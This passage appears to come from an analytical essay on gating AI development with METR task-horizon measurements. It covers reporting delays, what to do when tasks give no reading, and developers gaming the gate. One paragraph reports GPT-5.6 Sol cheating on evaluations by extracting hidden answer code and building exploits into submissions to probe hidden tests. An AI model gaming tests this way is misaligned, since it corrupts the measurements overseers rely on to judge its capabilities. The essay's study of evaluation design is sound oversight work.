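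When METR projected the horizons of OpenAI's models in 2025, it allowed for a lead of 60 days. Adding the roughly two months that passed before METR published a result for GPT-6 Astra gives a delay of about four months, slightly longer than the horizon takes to double. With that delay, a company may already have a model with a horizon above 80 hours when METR publishes one of 40. With a three-week lead and two weeks of testing, the delay is only a little over a month.

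Including internal models can also change the apparent slope. Mowshowitz notes that one could argue from public models alone that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. Anthropic's internal models make that hard to believe, and including the latest of them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9. dprkay thinks the data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. In either case, a trend based only on public models could underestimate the rate of progress, and the warning would then come late.

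A developer can avoid most of the delay by measuring its own models before its staff start using them widely. A government that relies on METR's chart cannot do this and should make its crossing date one to four months earlier. Even then, it may underestimate what the developer can do, because developers can run the same models with far more computing power than their customers use.

### When the task set gives no reading

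From May to November 2026, METR's tasks gave no reliable reading above 16 hours, so its published results could not show whether any model had passed 40 hours, let alone 167. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons would have more than tripled before METR released longer tasks. If a developer treats a missing reading as evidence that its model is below the threshold, its gate stops working just when models become capable enough to need it.

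One solution is to count a model as over the threshold if nobody can measure its task horizon. This rule would have triggered the 167-hour gate on 8 May 2026, six months before Anthropic's announcement. It also gives the developer a strong reason to pay for longer tasks. But it makes every threshold above 16 hours take effect on the same day. A developer with a threshold of one working year, which the current trend reaches in summer 2028, would have had to act more than two years early.

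A better rule keeps projecting from the last reliable estimate and uses the shortest doubling time in the interval, which was 100 days in February 2026. From 12 hours, the projected horizon reaches 167 hours in February 2027, so the gate takes effect in August 2026. The developer can postpone that date only with a new measurement that shows a shorter horizon. The rule still gives the developer a reason to pay for new tasks, but doesn't treat a distant threshold as close.

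Longer tasks would not solve every measurement problem. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, depended heavily on how it treated cheating. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

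METR's usual practice of counting cheating as failure could trigger a gate too late, because a model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting successful cheating as success gives an upper estimate. For the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, this would trigger the alarm almost two months sooner. A developer should calculate both figures and use the higher one to decide whether to investigate further.

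### Gaming and the fuller assessment

A gate based on one number gives a developer a reason to keep that number low. The developer could give evaluators a small token budget, delay their access to a new model, or train less on tasks like METR's. The agent's instructions can also affect the number, because METR believes they influence how often a model cheats.

The usual reply is that the horizon should only trigger a fuller assessment, not decide anything by itself. Developers then have less to gain from gaming the number, because a low horizon does not count as proof that a model is safe. False alarms are also much less disruptive, since they take a few weeks of evaluators' time instead of halting training.

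METR has already done both short and long assessments of this kind. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released in September 2026, METR (2026) had ten business days to test it on five tasks, including a competition to train a small language model quickly and a test of conceptual reasoning. It asked whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while the model was in development. METR's longer study at Anthropic took eleven weeks. The best horizon grows by more than 60% in that time, so a developer should count the weeks such a study takes as part of its six months' notice.

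A developer can influence a fuller assessment too. Anthropic could edit the summary of the Opus 5.5 evaluation, although METR approved the final text. In the longer study, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and to say whether its findings depended on that evidence. But METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it.

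The reply to the gaming objection therefore works only with additional rules. Some assessments should happen on fixed dates, so that a developer cannot avoid them by keeping its models' measured horizons low. The gate also needs a default for unclear results. For example, a rule could require the developer to strengthen its security when the central projection puts the threshold within six months, unless the assessment finds good evidence that the danger is further away.

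One assessment would not have been enough in 2026. If the upper limit for Opus 4.6 had triggered an eleven-week study in February, the study would have finished in early May and probably found little danger, since METR accepted that month that the risk from automated research was very low. Repeating the study once per doubling time would have produced another result in late August. By then, Anthropic privately estimated that AI had nearly doubled its pace of progress, so assessors with access to that estimate could have given more than two months' warning.
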